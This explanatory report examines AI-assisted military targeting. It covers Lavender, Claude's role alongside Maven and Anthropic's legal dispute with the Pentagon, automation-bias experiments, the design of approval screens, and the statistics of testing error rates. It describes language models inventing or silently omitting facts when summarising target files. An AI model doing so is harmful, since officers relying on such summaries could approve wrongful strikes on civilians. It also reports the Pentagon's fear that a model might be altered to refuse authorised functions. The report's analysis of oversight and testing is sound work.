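The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on how officers used the results. The army has not published the sample test or the system's records, so the 90% figure is still a claim by anonymous sources.

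### What language models add

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse text. It can summarise a long intelligence file, find reports that refer to the same place by different names, and draft a target description for an officer to edit. Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, has been used alongside Maven for such tasks. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The accounts may differ partly because they use the word "target" differently, since a point of interest can become a target after people review it.

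Language models sometimes invent facts. Suppose a file contains a 2013 report that a building is a barracks and a 2019 note that it may now be a school. A model summarising the file might write that a 2025 image confirmed the barracks, although no such image exists. If every statement in the summary links to its source, an officer can discover the error by trying to open the image.

Omissions are harder to notice. If the model leaves out the 2019 note, every statement in the summary may still be true and every link may still work. The officer would have to read the whole file to find the missing note, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A model also can't summarise a note in a system it can't access.

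Language models can also make uncertain statements sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. The models are now old and the texts were scientific, so the figure does not apply directly to current models or intelligence files. But a similar mistake could turn "possibly still a barracks in 2013" into "a barracks".

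Testers therefore need to measure how often the model omits facts separately from how often it invents them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target files contain a fact that rules out an attack, and that the model leaves out such facts 4% of the time. Two of the 50 facts will be missing from the summaries. A test that only checks whether the summaries' statements are true will not detect either omission, so testers have to use files whose decisive facts they already know.

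### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about using language models in autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Because US policy allows autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" could include them.

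Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most capable AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions, and said that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Claude's error rates on targeting tasks do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot use them to test his claim. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons also left Claude available for systems in which a person authorises each attack, where an invented or missing fact in a summary could still lead to a wrong strike.

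In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The department's case was about whether it could rely on Anthropic as a supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of the two designations. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

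On reliability, Anthropic was concerned about the model's mistakes, while the Pentagon was concerned about restrictions that might stop the model from working when the military needed it. The Pentagon's argument does not address Anthropic's, because a model that never refuses an instruction can still misidentify a target. The court ruled on what a procurement law allows, not on whether frontier models are accurate enough for autonomous weapons.

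Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In August, a federal judge in a separate California case had struck down the Pentagon's other designation, made under a different law, and ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

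Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

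## What the person authorising fire needs to see

To check the software's proposal, an officer needs information that could prove it wrong. If the screen shows only a picture, the label "military truck" and a button marked "approve", the officer has almost no way to tell whether the software is right.

### What should be on the screen

The table shows what this information might look like for one truck.

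| Item | What the officer might see | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | All the video of the truck, uncropped and without the software's markings | A load of hay, or children beside the road |
| Age and source of each item | Video from four minutes ago, and a 2019 report of an army depot nearby | Old evidence, or two reports with the same origin |
| Alternative labels | Military truck 0.71, civilian lorry 0.26 | A close second choice |
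| Evidence against the proposal | A working receiver within range has detected no military radio | A conflict between sources |
| Expected civilian harm | Two houses nearby, with an estimated five people at home | Possible excessive harm, or an estimate that nobody has checked |
| Time | Nine minutes until the truck reaches a town | Whether there is time for another look |

The scores beside the labels are useful only if testers have compared such scores with real results.

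Software that combines many sources also leaves some information out. The British Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out what the ministry wants from industry, describes a warship system that merges data from satellites, drones and other sensors while "filtering out the noise". A report that contradicts all the others can easily look like noise. The ministry also wants users to be able to trace information back to its source. This would help an officer only if they could open and read the original before deciding.

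The screen should also list the checks nobody has made. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) points out that human oversight failed to catch the error at Minab. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that officials told Bloomberg it was not uncommon for users of tools such as Maven to understand them differently from what the contract says. A line reading "nobody has compared this record with a recent image" would have made it harder for staff to assume that the software had made that comparison.

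Sometimes the officer needs evidence that nobody has collected yet. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, explains why a radio signal may not be enough to justify a strike. Direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range, and an enemy can transmit false signals. Unless the target is somewhere remote and unpopulated, staff will need to confirm it with cameras or imaging radar, which other units will also want. The officer can therefore get another look only if an aircraft or satellite is available.

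### How much a reviewer can add

In the original example, the software sends 39 reports to an officer, and 19 of them are military trucks. The benefit of the officer's review depends on two rates: the share of true reports the officer approves (*a*) and the share of false reports the officer rejects (*r*). After the review,

precision = (19 × *a*) / (19 × *a* + 20 × (1 − *r*)).

| Reviewer | Military trucks approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision |
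|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Approves every true report, rejects 30% of false ones | 19 | about 14 | 58% |
| Approves every true report, rejects 80% of false ones | 19 | about 4 | 83% |
| Approves 60% of true reports, rejects 80% of false ones | about 11 | about 4 | 74% |

Even the best reviewer in the table approves four strikes on the wrong vehicles. A reviewer who approved every true report would have to reject about 19 of the 20 false ones to reach 95% precision.

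An army cannot work out these rates by counting approvals. Suppose two officers each approve 23 of the 39 reports. The first approves all 19 trucks and 4 other vehicles, and the second approves 11 trucks and 12 other vehicles. Then 83% of the first officer's approvals are correct, but only 48% of the second's are.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder, because its errors are rarer and people tend to miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer whose software is right 98% of the time will see about one false report in 50 and may stop expecting any. Supervisors could counter this by mixing in practice reports with known answers, as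 long as no practice report could lead to a real strike.

### Why the reviewer may repeat the software's mistakes

The 20 false reports are hard to judge because they are the vehicles, out of 980, that the software rated most like military trucks. If the officer judges them from the same pictures, many will look like military trucks to the officer too. A reviewer who catches only 30% of false reports repeats the software's mistake on the other 70%, like a second camera that shares most of the first one's errors.

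The way software chooses a picture can make this worse. Suppose a drone films a civilian lorry from ten clearly different angles, and the software has an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for a military truck from each. The chance of at least one mistake is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the software makes one and sends the officer only the view with the highest score for "military truck", the officer sees the angle from which the lorry looks military but not the other nine, which might show crates of vegetables.

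King's College London's *We need to talk about trust* describes how a fighter aircraft's sensors can identify threats, combine the information and rank it before the pilot sees a proposed target. The pilot makes the final decision to attack, but can add little assurance without being able to question the data behind the proposal.

Designers could give the officer a source that the software did not use. They could also show the officer the video and ask what the vehicle is before showing the software's label, so that the label cannot influence the answer.

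### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead someone to approve a wrong proposal even though contrary evidence is on the screen. It can also lead them to overlook something because the software gave no warning, as when an officer sees people near a truck but fires because the civilian-harm display shows no alert.

The opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice. It can make an army miss real targets and endanger civilians. If software has given dozens of false warnings about protected buildings, a crew may dismiss a correct one about a clinic. Officers therefore need to be able to tell when the software is wrong, not just be told to trust it less.

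### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

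If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introduction to AI could lead officers to trust it more than complete beginners do. But the participants were members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about trained crews.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

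When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They were right about 70% of the time before the robot's advice and only about half the time after it. The experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians harmed by strikes, so participants had some reason to take the decision seriously. The task tested memory, though, and a real officer could replay the video. The result is most relevant where an officer has seen something only briefly and cannot look again.

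Training may not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice throughout scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and could check it against their professional knowledge.

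The effort it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A targeting screen that needs one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse could push officers towards approval in the same way. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

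### Explanations, confidence displays and delays

Designers often try to help reviewers by explaining why software chose a label, for example by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it, but this has a poor record. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. A highlight over the cargo bed could make the label "military truck" look better supported even if the vehicle was a farm lorry.

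Confidence displays have done slightly better. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can improve on the software only if they have information it lacks, particularly in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

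*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review covering 106 experiments, supports this caution. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Displaying explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These averages cover many kinds of task, so a well-designed targeting screen could still help.

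Forcing people to think first looks more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about the ingredients of meals. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with simple explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an army that chose its screens by user preference could easily choose less effective ones.

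A delay by itself gives an officer no new information. An officer who spends 30 seconds looking at the same cropped image might only become more certain of a mistake, whereas the full video might reveal in that time that a truck is carrying hay. A moving target may also reach a town during the delay.

### When an approval should expire

An approval to fire may no longer be justified if the scene around the truck changes, so the officer and the weapon's crew both need to know which changes cancel it.

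Suppose someone enters the danger area around the truck once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that at least one person has entered after *t* minutes is

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

That is about 10% after one minute, 39% after five and 63% after ten. An approval based on an empty scene might be reasonable for a minute on this road but not for ten, and on a busier road it could expire in seconds. Keeping a camera on the truck can extend the approval, as long as somebody watches the picture and can still stop the attack.

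The screen should state when the approval expires and the conditions it depends on, such as "this truck, at this crossroads, with nobody within 100 m, until 12.07". Approvals for a category of targets need tighter limits, because the officer has not seen any of the scenes in which the weapon will fire.

If the link is lost, the officer can no longer cancel the attack. An observer may clearly see a bus arrive after the link fails and still be unable to stop the weapon. US policy in Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within the time and area their commanders intended, or to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement if it reaches either limit.

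But the bus may arrive while the weapon is still inside its time and area limits. The weapon's own sensors then have to detect the change, or the crew must have decided in advance what happens if they lose contact. If the target is a truck in a town, the safer default is to abort once nobody can confirm that the road is still clear. A missile attacking a warship far from other vessels could more reasonably continue. Aborting also carries risk, because the weapon needs somewhere safe to come down.

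### How long do officers really take?

Published figures for targeting speed often measure different things. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed in March 2026 that AI tools were cutting targeting work from hours to seconds, according to Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026). His claim covers a workflow that may include searching files and preparing a proposal, so it does not show how long an officer spent on the final decision.

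Strike counts do not measure how much review each target received. Some reports put the number of US strikes on Iran at nearly 900 in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. But staff may have spent days reviewing many of those targets before the war, and dozens of officers may have worked in parallel. At Minab the database was years out of date, so the speed of the final approval was only one possible weakness.

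In the clearest account of an individual check, an Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that the officer called himself "a stamp of approval". The Israeli army disputes the account, and neither side has published logs showing how long officers usually took.

Official inquiries give firmer figures for the time available in a few cases. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide. The people who attacked the wrong car in Kabul in 2021 had followed it for about eight hours. More time would probably have helped the Patriot crew, but in Kabul the problem was how people interpreted the evidence.

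The time available for each review also depends on the number of proposals. Tollast and colleagues cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 250 hours, or 11 desks staffed round the clock. At 20 seconds each, one desk could review all 3,000. An army that plans to cut its targeting staff while producing more proposals should therefore say how long it expects each review to take.

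Digital logs could settle many of these disputes by recording when a proposal appeared, which images the officer opened and when the officer decided. The Ministry of Defence asks for audit trails that nobody can alter and a record of the whole digital decision chain. Such a log would show if an officer had approved a proposal before the original video opened, though it would not prove that the officer had thought carefully.

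### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is a British programme to connect the armed forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025 and promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as decision support for human operators. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the army's related Asgard programme has contracts with 26 companies for software that helps people make targeting decisions.

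POST gives two hypothetical examples. In one, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are a threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position and the system matches it to a weapon, but POST does not say who approves the attack.

The ministry's Challenge Book is ambiguous on the same point. It requires humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The intended meaning may be the reverse, because in the accompanying scenario commanders receive recommendations and human operators validate the AI's outputs. Suppliers will build software from this document, so the ministry should correct the wording.

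In November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published documents about the programme that included the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase can be reconciled with that position if the default covers only tasks such as moving data or redirecting a drone's camera, but this is much harder if software would normally authorise strikes and a person would see only unusual cases.

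Having people review only the reports the software is unsure about would be a weak safeguard against its confident mistakes. Suppose the software refers its ten least certain reports, seven of them false, to an officer and acts on the other 29 itself. Even if the officer judges all ten correctly, the software will still attack about 13 vehicles that are not military trucks. Precision rises only from 49% to about 60%, because most of the false reports never reach the officer.

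The programme's team adopted the principle that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The RUSI paper, quoted by UK Defence Journal, objects that safeguards add steps and so cannot speed up a targeting cycle, even when software carries them out. That is true of a second look at a truck, which takes time however good the software is. But some safeguards take almost no time, such as an automatic comparison with a no-strike list, and preparing legal limits in advance can prevent an argument during an attack. The team's principle becomes dangerous if it leads officials to drop the checks that cannot be made faster.

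RUSI also expects that, in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to authorise most strikes. A junior commander may have no lawyer nearby and little intelligence beyond what is on the screen. The information about age, alternatives and civilian harm therefore has to be clear enough for that person to use, often over a poor connection.

British policy on human involvement may be changing. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" comes from *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence's policy statement on military AI. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that ministers have been re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but also an ability to "take the human out of the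 loop when required".

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for the use of force and be involved in using weapons that select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. His wording could describe an officer approving each truck or approving a category of trucks before launch. It does not establish whether the officer would see the evidence for any particular strike.

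## How error rates are calculated and how much testing they require

An officer who cannot examine the evidence for each strike depends on the software's error rates, so testers have to measure them before anyone uses the system. The army should first decide what share of the reports may be wrong. Testers can then work out what false-alarm rate that limit requires and how many trials they need to demonstrate it.

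In the original truck example, 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military trucks and the software reports 19 of them. If the army wants 99% of reports to be correct, those 19 correct reports leave room for only about 0.19 false ones on average (19 ÷ 99). The false reports come from 980 other vehicles, so the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 0.19 ÷ 980, or about 1 in 5,100. That is roughly 100 times lower than the 2% in the original example. In general,

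*f* = *d* × *b* × (1 − *P*) / (*P* × (1 − *b*)),

where *P* is the precision the army wants and *d*, *b* and *f* are the detection probability, base rate and false-alarm rate as before.

### The rule of three

Suppose the software's false-alarm rate is *p*. The chance that it makes no false reports in *n* independent encounters with non-targets is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want software that only just fails the requirement to have no more than a 5% chance of getting through, so they set

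(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. So if testers see no errors in *n* trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, and says it works for samples of more than 30 patients.

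Demonstrating a false-alarm rate below 1 in 5,100 therefore takes about 15,300 encounters with no false reports. A test with 300 encounters and no false reports supports only the claim that the rate is below 1%. At 1%, the software would wrongly report about ten of the 980 other vehicles, and only 66% of its reports would be correct.

The number of trials depends heavily on how common the targets are.

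| Military trucks per 1,000 vehicles | Highest false-alarm rate for 99% precision | Error-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 104 | about 310 |
| 20 | 1 in 5,100 | about 15,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 52,000 | about 156,000 |

An army that tests its software for a tank battle may have very little evidence about how the software would perform in a district with a few military trucks among heavy civilian traffic.

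Weapons tests often produce perfect records from only a few trials. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that the THAAD missile-defence system intercepted all 12 of its targets in tests between 2007 and 2015, which its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, presents as a "100% success rate". With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than the rule of three and gives an upper limit of 22% for the failure rate. The 12 targets came from only ten flight tests, and if two intercepts in the same test count as one trial, the limit rises to 26%.

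### What happens after an error

If the software makes one false report, testers need about 24,000 encounters in total to support the same claim, and if it makes two they need about 32,000. They have to decide in advance how they will respond to an error. If they plan for 15,300 encounters but extend the test to 24,000 when exactly one error occurs, software that only just fails the requirement has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. If the developers correct the fault instead, the testers have a new version and should normally start counting again.

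A test can also reject good software. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats this as a separate risk and chooses the number of trials to limit both the chance of rejecting good software and the chance of passing bad software. Software with half the permitted false-alarm rate would make one or two false reports in 15,300 encounters on average, so it would usually fail a test that allows none. A test with about 99,000 encounters that allows up to 12 false reports would pass this software about four times in five, but would pass software exactly at the permitted rate only one time in 20. Developers may therefore have good reason to want a longer test.

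The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars and comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion to give a fleet that really was 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test.

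Encountering 15,300 vehicles would be easier by comparison, since a drone that passes 980 non-targets on each mission would do so in 16 missions. But somebody has to establish what each vehicle really was, which would take about 2,550 hours at ten minutes per vehicle. These labels must also be much more accurate than the software. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, about 15 of the 15,300 will be wrong, which is more than enough to create or hide the errors the test is meant to detect.

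### What counts as an independent trial

The rule of three assumes that each trial gives the software a fresh chance to fail. Successive frames of the same lorry do not, because if the software labels the first frame correctly it will probably label the next one correctly too. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials in such data as

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

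where *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per vehicle and *r* is the correlation between results for frames of the same vehicle. Suppose testers have 300 frames of each of 50 lorries, 15,000 in all. With a correlation of 0.9, these are worth about 56 independent trials, and a clean result would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 5%. Someone who counted every frame would claim a rate below 1 in 5,000.

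Frame counts can also make training data look more varied than it is. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames. That many frames of film would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, depending on the frame rate. Wood and colleagues accept that the developers probably chose still images with care, which could make them much more varied than film frames. A buyer would need to know how many different vehicles, places and days the images covered.

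Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by the software as a trial, not each camera sample. They note that even successive decisions may be linked, so treating them as independent is only an approximation. For the truck software, a reasonable trial is one encounter with a different vehicle. Testers should spread the encounters over many days and places, because 980 lorries filmed in one morning share light, weather and camera settings.

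The trials must also resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that test cases should occur about as often in the test as they would in operation. In one of its examples, where the assessor suspects that the trials are not independent, a growing run of error-free tests first raises the assessor's justified confidence and then lowers it, because an extremely long run may have another explanation, such as test cases that were too easy or a checking procedure that missed errors. If targeting software made no mistakes in 100,000 encounters, testers would be wise to check the ground truth before relying on that result.

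### Errors per vehicle, per mission and per strike

The same software can have very different error rates depending on what the tester divides the number of errors by. The table is based on a false-alarm rate of 1 in 5,100 and four-hour missions with 980 non-targets each. In this example, the software examines 100 images of every vehicle and reports the vehicle if at least one image looks like a military truck.

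| Errors counted per | Rate |
|---|---|
| Image | about 1 in 510,000 |
| Non-target vehicle | 1 in 5,100 |
| Hour | one every 21 hours |
| Mission | about one every five missions |
| Strike, if every report leads to one | 1 in 100 |

All five figures are correct. A manufacturer might prefer the first, but a commander planning a mission needs the fourth. Estimating the harm from a campaign requires the fifth and the number of strikes.

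A small error rate can produce many errors if an army uses the software often enough. If the uses are independent and each has an error rate of *p*, the chance of at least one error in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. On the figures above, the chance of at least one false report is about 17% in a single mission and 85% in ten. One European general hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a force struck that many at 99% precision, about 30 strikes a day would be wrong.

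The error rate of the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Besides the two firings at friendly aircraft, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. The two mistakes amount to about 1 in 20,000 friendly sorties, but 18% of these 11 engagements. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and also recommended more operator control. These findings are consistent because they concern different rates.

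### Using prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. This knowledge may come from an earlier version, laboratory tests or a similar product. With Bayesian methods, testers express it as a probability before the test, called a prior, and update it as results arrive.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) stresses that "confidence" has a different meaning in Bayesian analysis than in the rule of three. In the rule of three, 95% confidence means that software with an error rate exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. In Bayesian analysis, it means that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below the limit. An officer who hears "95% confidence" will probably assume the Bayesian meaning, whichever method the testers used.

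It is hard to justify an exact prior probability for every possible error rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement. Suppose an assessor believes, before the test, that the truck software probably has a false-alarm rate at least ten times lower than the limit of 1 in 5,100. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly ten times lower than the limit if this belief is right and just above the limit if it is wrong.

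| Belief before the test that the software is ten times better than required | Error-free encounters needed for 95% Bayesian confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 16,700 |
| 75% | about 10,500 |
| 90% | about 4,200 |

Prior evidence can therefore cut the required testing by nearly three-quarters, but only if the assessor was already 90% sure. If the assessor starts at even odds, the conservative method requires slightly more testing than the rule of three. The saving depends on whether the earlier evidence applies to the new use. Good results in a desert would do little to justify a 90% prior for a snowy town, and a manufacturer benefits from a generous prior. Armies should ask someone independent to set the prior before the test results are known.

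### Simulation and stress tests

Simulated encounters cost little to run, and testers know for certain what each vehicle is. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) states that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence. A million simulated encounters without a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate below about 3 in a million, but only for simulated vehicles. Suppose one real lorry in 1,000 carries a load that the simulation leaves out, and the software mistakes a fifth of those lorries for military trucks. Those errors alone give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 5,000, which exceeds the limit. To find out how far they can trust the simulation, testers have to run a sample of the same encounters both in simulation and with real vehicles, then compare the errors.

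Stress tests need fewer encounters because they concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose 1% of civilian vehicles are flatbed lorries that look much like military trucks, and these lorries cause all the false reports. The overall rate will be below 1 in 5,100 if the rate for these lorries is below about 2%. Testers can show this with about 153 clean encounters with these lorries, instead of 15,300 with civilian vehicles in general.

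This hundredfold reduction in testing is valid only if the flatbed lorries make up about 1% of the traffic and the software makes almost no mistakes about the other 99%. An error rate of 1 in 5,000 among those other vehicles would alone account for all the errors allowed. Testers also tend to choose cases that look difficult to people, but software can fail on an image that a soldier would find easy. Stress tests are very good at finding faults, but passing one shows a low overall error rate only if the testers chose the right cases.

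Another shortcut is to test the software and the officer separately, but this takes nearly as long as testing them together. If 300 encounters without a false alarm show that the software's false-alarm rate is below 1%, and 150 correct rejections show that the officer approves fewer than 2% of false reports, multiplying the two limits gives about 1 in 5,000. But the officer's 2% must apply to the vehicles that the software falsely reports, which are likely to be the hardest ones. Software with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 15,000 encounters to produce 150 such cases. Multiplying the two upper limits also overstates the risk, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining results from the rule of three compounds their pessimism.

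### Conditions and kinds of error

An overall error rate can hide a very poor result in one condition. Suppose testers record 30 false reports in 153,000 encounters, a rate of 1 in 5,100. If 2% of the encounters took place in snow and all 30 errors occurred there, the rate in snow is about 1 in 100. A commander who relied on the overall rate when using the software in snow would get about 50 times as many false reports as expected.

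An error-free test has the same weakness. If 2% of its 15,300 encounters took place in snow, those 306 encounters are only enough to show that the error rate in snow is below about 1%. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 5,100 in each of ten conditions would take about 153,000 encounters. Salako and Muhammad define such conditions narrowly. In their example, urban driving by day on dry roads is one condition, and changing only the car's speed band creates another. An army could not test every combination of weather, terrain and viewing angle to this standard, so it has to either argue that some conditions are similar enough to combine or forbid using the software in untested conditions.

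Some errors are also more serious than others. The software may miss a military truck, or mistake a burnt-out wreck or an ambulance for one. If testers add these errors together, the total could improve while the software mistakes more ambulances for trucks, because it mistakes fewer wrecks. Each type of serious error therefore needs its own limit and trials. If one non-target vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, a random test of 15,300 non-target vehicles will include about 77 ambulances. Even if the software labels all 77 correctly, testers can conclude only that it mistakes fewer than about 4% of ambulances for military trucks. Showing a rate below 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 encounters with ambulances, and in practice most would have to be staged or simulated.

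Failing to record the type of error can make software look better than it is. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who learn that a safety monitor has failed once. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss can never regain 95% confidence, however many successes follow, while an assessor with the same beliefs who doesn't know the type can regain it after a finite number of successes. This extreme result depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but it is a strong reason to log false alarms and misses separately from the start.

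### Comparing the software with soldiers

People who favour these systems often argue that software need not be perfect, only better than the soldiers who would otherwise make the decision. Colijn and Podar, who are critical of autonomous weapons, say the main advantage claimed for these weapons is greater precision and fewer deaths among civilians and combatants. If software caused fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers in the same missions, refusing to use it because it sometimes failed would lead to more of these deaths.

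Supporters of self-driving cars make the same case. Courthouse News quotes David Groves, a RAND researcher, as saying that early self-driving cars could save lives while they improve, if people accept that the cars will make some mistakes, though fewer than human drivers. He acknowledged that society may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people.

For cars, at least, the human error rate is roughly known, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and the authorities count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock still consider it uncertain because one year's figures are only an estimate, many crashes and injuries go unreported, and human driving is changing. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

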